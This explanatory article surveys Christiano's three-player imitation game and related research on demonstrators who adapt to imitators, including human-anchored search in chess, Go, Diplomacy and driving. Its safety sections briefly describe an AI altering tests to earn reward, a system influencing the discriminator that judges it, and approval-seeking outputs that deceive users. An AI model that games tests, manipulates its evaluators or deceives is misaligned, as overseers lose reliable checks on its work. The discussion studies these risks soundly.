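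Play continues until one of the players is stuck. If Eva cannot distinguish Arthur from Hugh, the training has worked, because Hugh always succeeds and Eva would have noticed if Arthur did not. If Hugh cannot find a way to accomplish the task that looks like Arthur's work, or Arthur cannot find a way to look like Hugh, Eva can still tell them apart and the training has failed.

The rule that Hugh must succeed also means that Arthur can't pass as Hugh by failing. In the block-stacking example, a collapsed pile would immediately identify Arthur. But real people can't follow the rule perfectly. If Hugh still drops 5% of his piles by accident, an exact copy of him will drop 5% too.

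### What both of them can do

Christiano uses "intersection" for a system that can do only what both Hugh and Arthur can do. The overlap has to hold at every level of the task, so if Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, their intersection cannot move at all.

He derives a precise definition by asking what follows if training fails. Suppose that Arthur never learns to accomplish X. Hugh does accomplish it, and Eva can distinguish success from failure, so Eva can distinguish Hugh from Arthur. Eva's classifier divides the possible ways of accomplishing X into a set H, which it attributes to Hugh, and a set A, which it attributes to Arthur. Hugh must be unable to find a way in A, since otherwise he would switch to it. Arthur must be unable to find a way in H for the same reason. The intersection can therefore accomplish X, relative to Eva, if Eva cannot learn any division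 into H and A for which both of these hold:

- Hugh cannot learn to accomplish X by a means in A.
- Arthur cannot learn to accomplish X by a means in H.

Hugh can stack the blocks fast or slowly, while Arthur can only stack them slowly. If Eva attributes slow stacking to Arthur, Hugh can start stacking slowly. If she attributes it to Hugh, Arthur can already do it. Eva cannot stop both of them either way, so the intersection can stack blocks. If Hugh were unable to slow down, Eva could stop both by attributing fast stacking to Hugh and slow stacking to Arthur.

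The intersection depends on how much Eva can detect. If Eva notices every difference, a task is in the intersection only if both players can find the same way of doing it. If Eva has no clock, it cannot tell fast stacking from slow, so Arthur could pass as Hugh without Hugh slowing down. A weaker Eva thus makes more tasks trainable, but also lets Arthur's behaviour differ from Hugh's in more ways.

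Even with a good Eva, the intersection may be much weaker than either party. It can do only what both can do, and it loses tasks that both do well by different means. Long tasks are especially likely to be lost this way. If each of a task's ten stages has an independent 90% chance of allowing a shared method, the chance that all ten do is about 35%.

Christiano argues that this limit is in one sense the best anyone could hope for. If the intersection cannot do a task, it seems fair to say that Arthur cannot do it in a human-like way. But this argument assumes that Hugh's abilities are fixed. A different person, or the same person with better tools, could have a larger intersection with the same machine.

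Hugh and Arthur may also find it hard to settle on a shared method. Suppose there are two methods, and Hugh uses one while Arthur uses the other. If both respond to Eva by switching at the same moment, Eva can tell them apart again in the next round, and this could go on indefinitely. Mixing the two methods in equal proportions would solve the problem, but the players have to learn to do so.

### How Hugh finds out what to change

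In the video game with stars that only the person can collect, Hugh first has to discover that collecting them reveals he is human. In his Arbital comparison of the three-player game with Abbeel and Ng's method, Christiano writes that Hugh can learn this by playing and watching what makes Eva guess "human". If Eva's classifier is a weighted sum of features, Hugh may be able to read the weights directly. He then stops collecting stars and tries to score as highly as he can while still looking like the AI. Eva trains again on the new behaviour, and the process repeats.

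Suppose Hugh normally scores 1,000 points, 200 of them from stars. If he cannot replace those points, he now scores 800, and that is the most Arthur can be expected to score by learning from him.

Most differences would be harder to remove. For example, the AI might take routes through the game that a person's hands cannot reproduce. Christiano suggests that Hugh could control the character through an AI assistant that accepts commands such as "move to point X", so that the small movements no longer look distinctively human. He also suggests using gradient descent to find a route close to Hugh's that Eva attributes to the AI. The second method is riskier because the search might find a weakness in Eva's network instead of a route that Arthur can follow. Adversarial examples in image recognition arise in a similar way.

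Hugh can adapt only if he understands what Eva is responding to. A number is enough to train Arthur, because an algorithm can use it to adjust a network over many thousands of attempts, but a person needs more guidance. Christiano proposes giving Hugh detailed feedback that he can learn from by trial and error, making Eva a classifier simple enough to inspect, or having Eva explain its judgements, though an explanation helps only if it describes what Eva actually responds to.

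This requirement may conflict with Eva's other job. Christiano notes that experiments with adversarial networks show that the discriminator and the imitator need to be kept about equally strong. As Arthur improves, Eva has to detect subtler differences, which Hugh may find harder to understand or act on.

Hugh's job could be easier if Eva moves first. If Eva is good enough to anticipate how he will approach the task, it can settle on a classifier before he begins. Hugh then has to study only that classifier, rather than every classifier Eva might learn. Christiano argues that the order of play doesn't change the essential character of a game between two opposing sides. This has been proved for simple games in which the players can choose randomly among strategies, but it isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

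He adds that researchers already do something similar informally. They tend to choose tasks that existing systems can manage and to demonstrate them in ways those systems can imitate. If this adjustment is an explicit part of training, people can ask in advance how it will work with more capable systems, when each hour of human help may cost more.

### Consulting Hugh only occasionally

Playing the full game for every decision would take far too much of Hugh's time. In the version Christiano proposes for everyday use, Arthur receives information about its situation and chooses an action x, which the system usually carries out. Occasionally, at random or because another system flags a possible mistake, the system pauses before acting and a round of the game begins.

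Hugh and Eva both study the situation without seeing x. Hugh can question Eva about how it will judge, and he can use other AI assistants. He then produces his own action x′, which should be what he wants Arthur to do and also look like Arthur's work. Eva sees both actions and guesses which is which. A correct guess gives Eva a payoff of 1 and Arthur a payoff of −1, and a wrong guess reverses the payoffs. If Eva is right with probability p, Arthur's expected payoff is 1 − 2p, which is zero when Eva guesses at chance.

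Arthur is trained to choose every action to maximise this payoff, assuming a round will follow. The rarity of rounds therefore does not change which action is best for Arthur, but it does mean there is less training data.

These payoffs show why Hugh's cooperation is necessary. Suppose he ignored Eva and kept stacking blocks as before, fast in 95% of trials and with a collapse in the other 5%. Eva, who sees the two results side by side, can identify Arthur unless both piles have collapsed. Arthur's expected payoff is then −1 + 0.05q, so its best choice is to fail every time. Comparing results in pairs restores the incentive that was missing when the discriminator judged one trial at a time. If Hugh instead stacks slowly and never fails, Arthur can expect 0 for stacking slowly and −1 for failing.

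If Hugh reviews a random one in a hundred decisions, 99% of harmful actions will still go ahead without his review. The system that looks for suspected mistakes is supposed to catch more of them, so the scheme depends heavily on how well that system works. The scheme also can't work when there is no time to pause for Hugh to study the situation, such as when a car is about to hit something.

### What the score measures

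Christiano's main safety argument is that neither AI system is trained to bring about any result in the world. Arthur's score depends on whether Eva mistakes its output for Hugh's, and Eva's depends on whether it guesses correctly. Only Hugh chooses actions for their results. Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

For example, a bug-fixing system rewarded for passing tests can increase its reward by altering the tests. In the three-player game, this would let Eva distinguish Arthur from Hugh, unless Hugh also alters tests. An action's effects change Arthur's score only if Eva uses them as evidence of who chose the action.

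Such evidence could provide extra protection. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so an Eva that can recognise a catastrophe should attribute it to Arthur. Designers could also block any action that Eva thinks probably came from Arthur. The threshold would need to be well above 50%, because Eva can only guess at chance on ordinary actions if Arthur imitates Hugh successfully. Suppose Arthur would take some harmful action once in a thousand decisions and Hugh once in a million. An ideal Eva would be 99.9% sure that the action was Arthur's, even if it could not distinguish them on anything else. But a real Eva might never have seen such an action in training, and it could miss harm that Arthur's output conceals.

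Another weak point in the argument is that Eva's verdict is an event in the world, so a system that planned ahead to get good verdicts might try to influence Eva directly. Ordinary adversarial training gives a network no obvious reason to plan this way, but whether imitators stay safe as they become more capable is a separate dispute.

Christiano expects Hugh to need a good deal of AI help, both to understand Eva and to find a way of working that Arthur can copy. This help raises a further problem, because if an assistant searches for the plan with the best results and Hugh simply accepts it, an AI system is choosing actions for their results after all.

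Hugh needs the assistants because the intersection of his abilities and Arthur's may otherwise be too limited to be useful. For example, a person who cannot crawl could steer a crawling robot, and another crawling robot could copy the recorded movements. Christiano also hopes to repeat the process, so that once Arthur has learned what it shares with Hugh, it can help him demonstrate something harder, which can then be used to train a more capable Arthur. He suggests that this could eventually produce performance far beyond human ability. But he calls it an open question whether the approach can use everything AI systems can do, and he is less confident in this repeated process than in a similar one that trains systems on human approval. If Hugh overlooks an assistant's mistake, the next Arthur will learn it as part of Hugh's behaviour.

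### The worst of both worlds?

Christiano hoped to combine the advantages of imitation with those of approval-directed training, in which a system does whatever its user would rate most highly. Approval works best when the system is too weak to fool the user, while imitation works best when it is capable enough to copy the user accurately. Christiano worried that a system with uneven abilities might be able to manipulate its user but not imitate them.

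The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen objected that the proposal sounds more like the worst of both worlds, or at least no better than imitation. The intersection can do only what both parties can do, so it loses whatever either does better than the other. Cohen also saw less need for a remedy, because he thought a good enough predictor of human behaviour would learn to do everything a person does that it is capable of learning. People who would prefer it to solve the task in some better way of its own are, in his view, asking for a safe and more capable kind of AI, which nobody yet knows how to build.

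The best reply is that Hugh has to change only what Arthur cannot copy. If Arthur can already imitate Hugh's normal behaviour, Hugh can carry on as usual, and the result is the same as with ordinary imitation. If Arthur cannot, ordinary imitation produces only the nearest behaviour Arthur can manage, which in the block-stacking example is constant failure. Better prediction would not help the robot, because it can already predict what the person will do but is too slow to do it. Slow stacking is worse than what the person can do, but much better than what the robot would learn from a demonstrator who did not slow down.

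The objection is stronger when the game is compared with approval-directed training. A user would happily approve of a robot that stacks blocks in 10 seconds, so approval-directed training could produce the same result without anyone changing how they work. It could also produce useful behaviour that no person can demonstrate. The three-player game gives up these advantages so that Arthur never has to search for outputs that a person will rate highly, some of which may earn the rating by deception. The game is therefore most useful for a system that could fool its user but still has important gaps in its ability to imitate them. As those gaps close, the game turns into ordinary imitation and Hugh's extra effort becomes unnecessary.

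### Teachers that adapt to their students

Nobody appears to have published a test of the full game with people. Roboticists have tested its central idea, that a demonstrator should adapt to the imitator, mostly with neural networks in both roles. They often train a teacher network with information the finished robot won't have, such as the exact position of every obstacle. A student network then learns to copy the teacher using camera images instead. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls a teacher "inimitable" if it relies on information the student lacks, because the student can then learn only the average of the teacher's actions. For example, if the teacher uses a map to choose left or right at a fork, a student without the map can only learn how often the teacher turns each way.

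In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained the teacher to avoid this problem. Their teacher maximises its task reward minus the KL divergence between its actions and the student's. This penalty steers it away from situations where the student would act differently. Training also adjusts the teacher's network directly to bring its actions closer to the student's. A third network uses the information the teacher already has to predict what the student would do, so the method doesn't need to simulate camera images at every step.

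The teacher here plays Hugh's part and the student plays Arthur's, while the measured divergence replaces Eva. Hugh must always accomplish the task, but this teacher can give up some reward to be easier to copy.

In one test, the teacher could tell a safe path through a maze from the lava around it, but the two looked the same to the student. An ordinary teacher took the path, and students trained by behavioural cloning or DAgger could not follow it. The adapted teacher went around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test run. The detour meant missing the small bonus that the task also gave for each new cell of the path.

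The results were less decisive when a simulated quadrotor had to fly past pillars using a camera. The adapted teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight so that the student could see the obstacles. Its student succeeded in 46% of flights, compared with 8% for DAgger and 5% for behavioural cloning. The same system without the adaptation reached 38%, so much of the gain came from other parts of the design. The teachers succeeded in over 98% of flights, so most of the gap between teacher and student remained.

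When the task was to open a drawer with a robot arm, the adapted teachers learned to keep the arm from hiding the handle. Messikommer and colleagues report success rates on this task of 77% for the student and 47% for DAgger in their text, but 88% and 34% in their table.

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) found that the penalty can make the teacher much worse. On a simulated control task called QuarterCheetah, an ordinary teacher scored 2,187 and a teacher trained with the penalty scored 963. The adaptation still helped the student, which scored 721, while students that copied the ordinary teacher scored below zero.

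Their own method restricts the information the teacher can use. It translates the teacher's and the student's observations into a shared representation. Training makes their encodings of the same situation similar and encodings of different situations distinct, so the representation tends to keep only what both can observe. The teacher then learns the task from this representation alone. On QuarterCheetah, the teacher scored 2,628 and its student 2,510.

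For the restriction to work, the task reward must not alter the representation. In the Corners task, the goal is in one of the four corners of a nine-by-nine grid, and only the teacher's observations show which one. With the restriction in place, teacher and student both reached the goal in every test. When Mammadov and colleagues let the reward alter the representation as well, the teacher still always succeeded, but the student succeeded only 28% of the time, because the representation again included information that only the teacher had.

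A perfect success rate can also hide a loss of speed. A teacher that knows the right corner can reach it from the centre in 4 moves, while one that has to try the corners in turn needs at least 16 on average. Both finish well within the 60-move limit, so both count as successes, just as slow and fast stacking would.

### People who adapt to robots

Experiments with human demonstrators come closer to Hugh's situation, though they leave out Eva's guessing. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) asked 15 people to demonstrate two tasks with a hand-held device shaped like a robot's gripper. People using such a device can easily make movements that the robot cannot reproduce.

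To estimate whether the robot could follow a movement, the system uses two models of how the robot moves. One predicts the command that would produce the movement, and the other predicts where that command would really take the robot's hand. For each of the six coordinates of position and orientation, the feasibility score is

exp( −|predicted − demonstrated| / σ ),

where σ sets how strict the score is. The average over the six coordinates is 1 when the robot can follow the movement exactly and approaches 0 when it cannot. Participants saw a coloured trace of their movement afterwards, felt the handle vibrate during difficult movements, or received both kinds of feedback.

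One task was to trace a circle. Participants often moved faster than the robot could until feedback led them to slow down, the same remedy as in the block-stacking example. Robots trained on demonstrations with both kinds of feedback succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 26.7% when participants received no feedback. On the other task, inserting a peg while avoiding an obstacle, the success rates were 90% and 0%.

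The robots trained with feedback also used a filter that discarded infeasible movements, but this can explain little of the difference, because they still succeeded 88% of the time on both tasks without it. Practice is a more serious alternative explanation. Every participant first gave the demonstrations without feedback, so some of the later improvement may have come from experience with the task.

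The form of the feedback mattered, which supports Christiano's view that Hugh has to understand Eva. Vibration alone worked better than the coloured trace for controlling speed (80% success against 60% in circle tracing), but the trace worked better for precise positioning (78% against 66% for the peg). Vibration alone also made circle tracing more tiring and frustrating. Neither kind of feedback showed participants how to correct a movement, and Takahashi and colleagues warn that people without specialist knowledge may need a lot of trial and error.

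Finding out what the robot can do also takes time. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface*, ran the robot for about two and a half hours to record 2,500 movements before anyone gave a demonstration in a smaller version of the study with four participants.

In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022), people adapted to what a robot had already learned. The system compares each new action with what the robot's current policy would do. It flags conflicts only in familiar situations, where an ensemble of five policies largely agrees, and accepts any action in unfamiliar ones. Participants first watched five examples of the existing style. As they gave their own demonstration, an indicator turned green or red. If more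 than 5% of the actions conflicted with the policy, the system rejected the demonstration and showed the worst parts next to a similar, acceptable example.

A real robot arm was tested on sliding a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. Its original policy succeeded 60% of the time. After four people each added five demonstrations without guidance, the average success rate fell to 30%, because some of them tilted the pan sideways while the original demonstrator had tilted it forwards. When the same people then worked with guidance, the average rose to 85%. The gain was much smaller in a simulated task with 16 participants, where each person worked under only one condition. The success rate was 13.3% for the original policy, 9.6% after unguided demonstrations and 15.7% after guided ones.

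Gandhi and colleagues point out that their system treats the original style as correct even when a new user has a good reason to prefer another. A robot that first learned to pour cereal before milk will guide everyone towards pouring cereal first. Hugh could face the same pressure. Arthur learns what Hugh wants only from his demonstrations, and each change Hugh makes to suit the machine may move them further from how he would choose to do the task.

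## Chess, Go and Diplomacy: strong play held close to human play

In Christiano's three-player game, the person changes how they work until the machine can follow. Researchers on board games have tried adapting the machine to people instead. They start with a network that copies people, then use search to improve its moves while penalising it for departing from what people play. Games suit these experiments because researchers can measure strength by wins, and human-likeness by how often the program chooses the move a person made in the same position.

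### Weak copies and strange champions

In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a family of chess networks trained by behavioural cloning on games from the website Lichess. Each network learned from players in a narrow band of Elo ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64%.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the Maia network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 appears to play clearly below their level in all but the fastest games. The weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they copy, because averaging over many players removes their individual mistakes. But as the players' ratings rise, the networks' strength rises more slowly. In Go, too, networks trained to imitate top players have not got past a middling expert level.

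This is probably because strong players look ahead, while a clone picks its move in a single pass through the network. That would explain why the clone keeps up in very fast games, where people have little time to calculate.

Programs that learn by self-play (playing against copies of themselves), such as AlphaZero, have the opposite problem. They reach superhuman strength at chess and Go without any human games, but people often find their moves hard to understand, even when they can query the program about a position. This doesn't make the program lose at chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it matters much more when players have to cooperate. Drivers at a four-way stop need a shared rule for who goes first, and self-play could settle on a perfectly good rule that no human driver uses. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized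 Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give language as the clearest example, since agents that learned to talk only among themselves would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

### Value minus a penalty

Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, searches for good moves but charges a price for leaving human play. It uses an anchor policy τ, a fixed policy cloned from human games, and looks for the policy π that maximises

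Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ),

where Q(a) is the estimated value of action a and λ sets the price.

Making an action slightly more probable changes the total at a rate of Q(a) − λ · ln(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ. At the best policy this rate is the same for every action, since otherwise moving probability from one action to another would raise the total. Solving for π gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a)/λ ).

The program therefore multiplies each human probability by a factor that grows with the action's value, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose people choose among three moves with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the moves are worth 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8.

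| λ | First move | Second move | Third move | Expected value | KL divergence from anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1 | 57% | 41% | 1% | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 46% | 49% | 6% | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 48% | 25% | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 9% | 90% | 0.77 | 3.83 |

At λ = 0.2, the program mostly chooses between the two moves that people often play, and slightly favours the better one. Most of the gain in value comes at lower λ, when the program starts to play the third move, which people almost never choose. The change is abrupt because λ is inside an exponential. Halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the third move's probability from a quarter to nine-tenths.

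The third move might be a simple one that most players overlook, or it might depend on a calculation that no person could do at the board. The penalty is the same in both cases, because it depends only on how often people play the move. KL penalties also have theoretical limits, and one failed in a test with language models, but in board games the method has worked well.

### When everyone adapts at once

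In a game with simultaneous moves, Q(a) depends on what the other players do, and they may be adapting too. Jacob and colleagues handle this with many rounds of simulated play. In each round every player samples an action, then works out what each of its own actions would have earned against the others' choices. After t rounds, its new policy is

π(a) ∝ exp( [ η · C(a) + tλη · ln τ(a) ] / [ 1 + tλη ] ),

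where C(a) is the total that action a would have earned so far and η is a learning rate. As t grows, the 1 in the denominator stops mattering and C(a)/t settles towards the average value Q(a), so the formula turns into τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

At the equilibrium, each player's policy is the best available given the others' policies and the penalty for leaving its own anchor. Jacob and colleagues proved that a player's average policy ends up within a KL divergence of D/λ of its anchor, where D is the largest possible reward. This bound is loose. With D = 1 and λ = 0.1, it allows a divergence of 10, while the policy in the example has a divergence of 0.68. For two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, they proved that the result is close to an equilibrium of the ordinary game, with an error that shrinks as λ does. Bakhtin and colleagues later showed that in such games the policies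 themselves converge, not only their averages.

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, which economists use to model people who make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. piKL adds information from human records about which actions people tend to consider.

### More human and stronger at once

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues could use Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero. The program explores one line of play at a time. At each position along the line, it follows the move with the highest value of

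Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / ( n(a) + 1 ),

where N counts earlier visits to the position and n(a) counts those that tried move a. At the end of the line, a network estimates who is winning, and the program updates Q for every move that led there. Its final policy is the share of visits that went to each move.

The constant c plays the same role as λ. When c is very large, the program reproduces the anchor, and when it is close to zero, the program picks whichever move looks best. Grill and colleagues had already shown that this search approximately solves a problem like piKL's, but with the KL divergence taken in the other direction. Jacob and colleagues did not find that the direction made much difference.

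For each move, the program ran 50 lines of play, and the tests checked how often its first choice matched the human move. The chess tests left out the opening moves and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

| Anchor, and players it predicts | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia1100, chess players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
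| Maia1500, chess players rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia1900, chess players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go network, professional players | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

The numbers in each row rise and then fall. Jacob and colleagues also had the searching program play 1,000 games at each setting against the clone without search. At some settings, the searching program won more than 90% of these games and still predicted human moves better than the clone did.

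Clones calculate less than the people they copy, so a little search makes them both stronger and more human. With more search, they calculate more than people do, and further gains in strength make them less human. It takes less search to reach this point when the players being copied are weaker. At c = 2, a clone with search already predicts 1100-rated players worse than the clone alone does, while its predictions of 1900-rated players are most accurate at that setting.

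McIlroy-Young and colleagues had earlier reported that search made Maia's predictions considerably worse. Jacob and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's use of standard chess engine settings, which are tuned for strength. Jacob and colleagues did not test their own program against people, so the win rates show only that it beats a clone that was too weak to begin with.

### Seven players who have to cooperate

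Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. Only one can win outright, but players can almost never succeed without help from others. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves. Under a common scoring rule, the players' scores add up to 1, so an equal share is 1/7, or about 14.3%.

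Jacob and colleagues' program looks one turn ahead. A cloned policy proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player, a network trained on human games estimates how good the results would be, and piKL finds an equilibrium among the proposals. The researchers measured strength by playing one copy of the program against six players using the cloned policy, and human-likeness by how well the program predicted orders in 226 human games.

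The clone without search predicted orders well but scored poorly, and search without an anchor did the reverse. With λ = 0.1, the program predicted as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than unanchored search and predicted about 6% more accurately. These values of λ are small because scores lie between 0 and 1. If one action is worth 0.01 more than another, that advantage multiplies its odds by only 1.1 at λ = 0.1, but by about 22,000 at λ = 0.001.

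In Diplomacy, unlike in chess and Go, search did not clearly improve on the clone's predictions. The new result was that a light anchor helped the program win. An unanchored search assumes that the other six players will also follow its equilibrium, but human-like players don't. In games among a mixed pool of eight agents, the anchored program averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best unanchored one and 7.9% for the clone. The gap between the top two is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance.

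Self-play without human data gave much worse results among human-like players. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned entirely by playing itself and became superhuman at a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player version, an agent based on human data did extremely poorly among six DORAs, but a single DORA also underperformed among six agents based on human data. DORA had apparently learned conventions that work only when everyone else shares them. Jacob and colleagues found that DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders. A related agent, which started as a model trained to imitate humans and then trained by self-play, predicted 37.8%, so starting from human play does not keep a system close to it once training rewards something else.

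### Diplodocus

Bakhtin and colleagues combined self-play with an anchor in an agent called Diplodocus. Their first change was to replace the single λ with a range of values. In each round of the equilibrium calculation, every player draws a λ at random. A higher λ represents a player who relies more on habit and less on calculation. In the earlier example, a population split evenly between λ = 1 and λ = 0.05 plays the three moves about 30%, 25% and 45% of the time. Planning against this mixture prepares an agent for both habitual and calculating opponents.

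The agent then chooses its own move as if its λ were very low. In the tournament version, the population's values ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1, while the agent played at 0.0001 after the first turn. It assumes that the other players do not know this and treat it as one more member of the population. It therefore expects human-like behaviour from everyone else and looks for the best reply. Its own moves may still respect human conventions, since breaking them puts it at a disadvantage when everyone else keeps to them.

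A simpler design would be to train an agent to beat clones. Bakhtin and colleagues built one, called BRBot, for comparison. But it can learn to rely on blunders that clones make and people rarely do.

The other change was to use the anchored search throughout self-play. On every turn of a training game, the program calculates an equilibrium. One network learns to propose the equilibrium's actions, and another learns to estimate how the game will go from there. The anchor stays fixed, so the agent keeps practising against human-like players who blunder less than the clone does. Of the two versions, Diplodocus-High trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1.

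Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people. The people knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. They received hourly pay, which removed one motive for colluding. The rankings cover the 43 participants, human and agent, who played at least five games.

| Player | Rank | Elo | Average score | Games |
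|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best people, or even that it clearly beats BRBot. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended roughly the first 80 games earlier than planned. The large gap between Diplodocus and DORA is more convincing, and it also appeared in games against a varied set of programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 29% and 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%. Three expert players judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and all three chose a version of it as the agent they would most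 like to cooperate with.

These results show that Diplodocus plays well with people, which is a weaker property than playing in a way people could imitate. Diplodocus-High's network kept predicting human orders well throughout training, while the unanchored agents drifted away from human play. But that measurement covered only the network, and Diplodocus-High chose its tournament moves through a further search, at a λ so low that the anchor constrained them very little.

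### How closely chess programs now match people

Chess researchers have since improved both the clones and the search added to them. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a network trained on 91 million Lichess games to predict a player's next move, how long the player will think about it, and who will win. When Allie searches, it explores a number of lines proportional to the predicted thinking time, so it searches most in positions where a person would think longest.

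Zhang and colleagues collected 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie without search performed at 2136 and a version of Maia at 2138. With a fixed amount of search on every move, Allie reached 2318. With the same average amount distributed by thinking time, it reached 2528, almost 400 points higher than without search. Its first choice matched the human move about as often with search (55.9%) as without (55.7%).

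The players knew they were facing a program, so their comments that it felt human are weak evidence. Several complained of late blunders and of long pauses when only one move made sense. Zhang and colleagues suggest a proper Turing test as a next step.

Newer clones predict human moves better than Allie does. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, which matches 57.1% of human moves on Allie's own test positions without any search, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 52.0% for Maia-2. Maia-3 also has less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. Part of the improvement comes from showing the network the previous seven positions, which may reveal a plan in progress. Monroe and colleagues also built a stronger chess engine with the same kind of network, and conclude that strength and human compatibility need not conflict. But they trained separate networks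 on separate data for the two purposes, so their result shows that one design can serve both without showing that a single player can be both strong and humanlike.

Search still matters at the highest level of play. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) leaves Maia-3 unchanged and takes its 16 most likely moves. The chess engine Stockfish evaluates each move, and a small network learns from human games how far to adjust Maia-3's probabilities based on those evaluations. The network thus learns how strongly to penalize departures from Maia-3's predictions in each position, instead of applying a single λ.

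The engine's evaluations hardly help predict the moves of players rated 2500 to 2800, reducing prediction error by about half a percent. The reduction is 4% at 2800 to 2900, 12% at 2900 to 3000 and 22% above 3000. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, the evaluations raise the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%. Carlson compared versions trained on the same data with and without the evaluations, so extra training data cannot explain the improvement. Carlson found a similar pattern in Go.

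Before filtering, 76% to 98% of the moves in Carlson's samples of players rated above 3000 came from declared bots or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson excluded these accounts, which left 105 players. If some of the rest secretly used an engine, their moves would also be easier to predict from engine evaluations. But predictions improved for 91% of the players, so a few cheats could not account for the whole effect.

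A match rate in the high fifties is better than it sounds. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which models individual amateurs, notes that a player does not always make the same move in the same position, so the highest possible accuracy is far below 100%. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises match rate for ignoring this variability. In the three-move example, a program that copied the players exactly, choosing the moves 60%, 39% and 1% of the time, would match a given player's move only 51% of the time. A program that always played the most common move would match 60% of the time, although no group of people plays so uniformly.

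### Anchored drivers

Driving depends on conventions as much as Diplomacy does, and it has become the main test of anchored self-play outside board games. Agents can learn to drive reliably in simulation through self-play alone. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained agents from scratch that nearly solved thousands of recorded traffic scenarios within a day on one graphics processor. But a reward for reaching a destination safely does not require an agent to drive as other drivers expect.

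In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) anchored self-play to a large model trained on human driving. Their agents received extra reward for actions to which the model assigned high probability, and a KL penalty for departing from it. A Waymo benchmark scores how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for ordinary self-play and 0.716 for an earlier method with a human anchor. The best imitation model, which also served as the anchor, scored 0.766 but ran about a tenth as fast.

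It was unclear how much human data an anchor needs until Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) varied the amount in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained a policy to imitate a small sample of human driving, then used it as the anchor for the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated self-play. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. In tests, they placed one trained car among vehicles that replayed recorded human journeys.

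| Training | Human driving data | Collisions at fault | Left the road | Waymo realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| Imitation, with further tuning in simulation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. Ten minutes was too little, because although at-fault collisions fell to 1.4%, collisions of all kinds rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. The anchored cars' collisions were also less severe, with 2% involving a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for the unanchored cars. In the videos, the anchored cars kept larger gaps, did not cut in and gave way at junctions.

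The anchored cars drove more like people, but they took 64 time steps on average to finish a journey that took the others 38, and they left the road more than twice as often. Whether the delay counts as worse performance depends on what the reward leaves out. Cornelisse and colleagues argue that people aim to arrive on time rather than as early as possible, so the slower pace may be closer to what a passenger wants.

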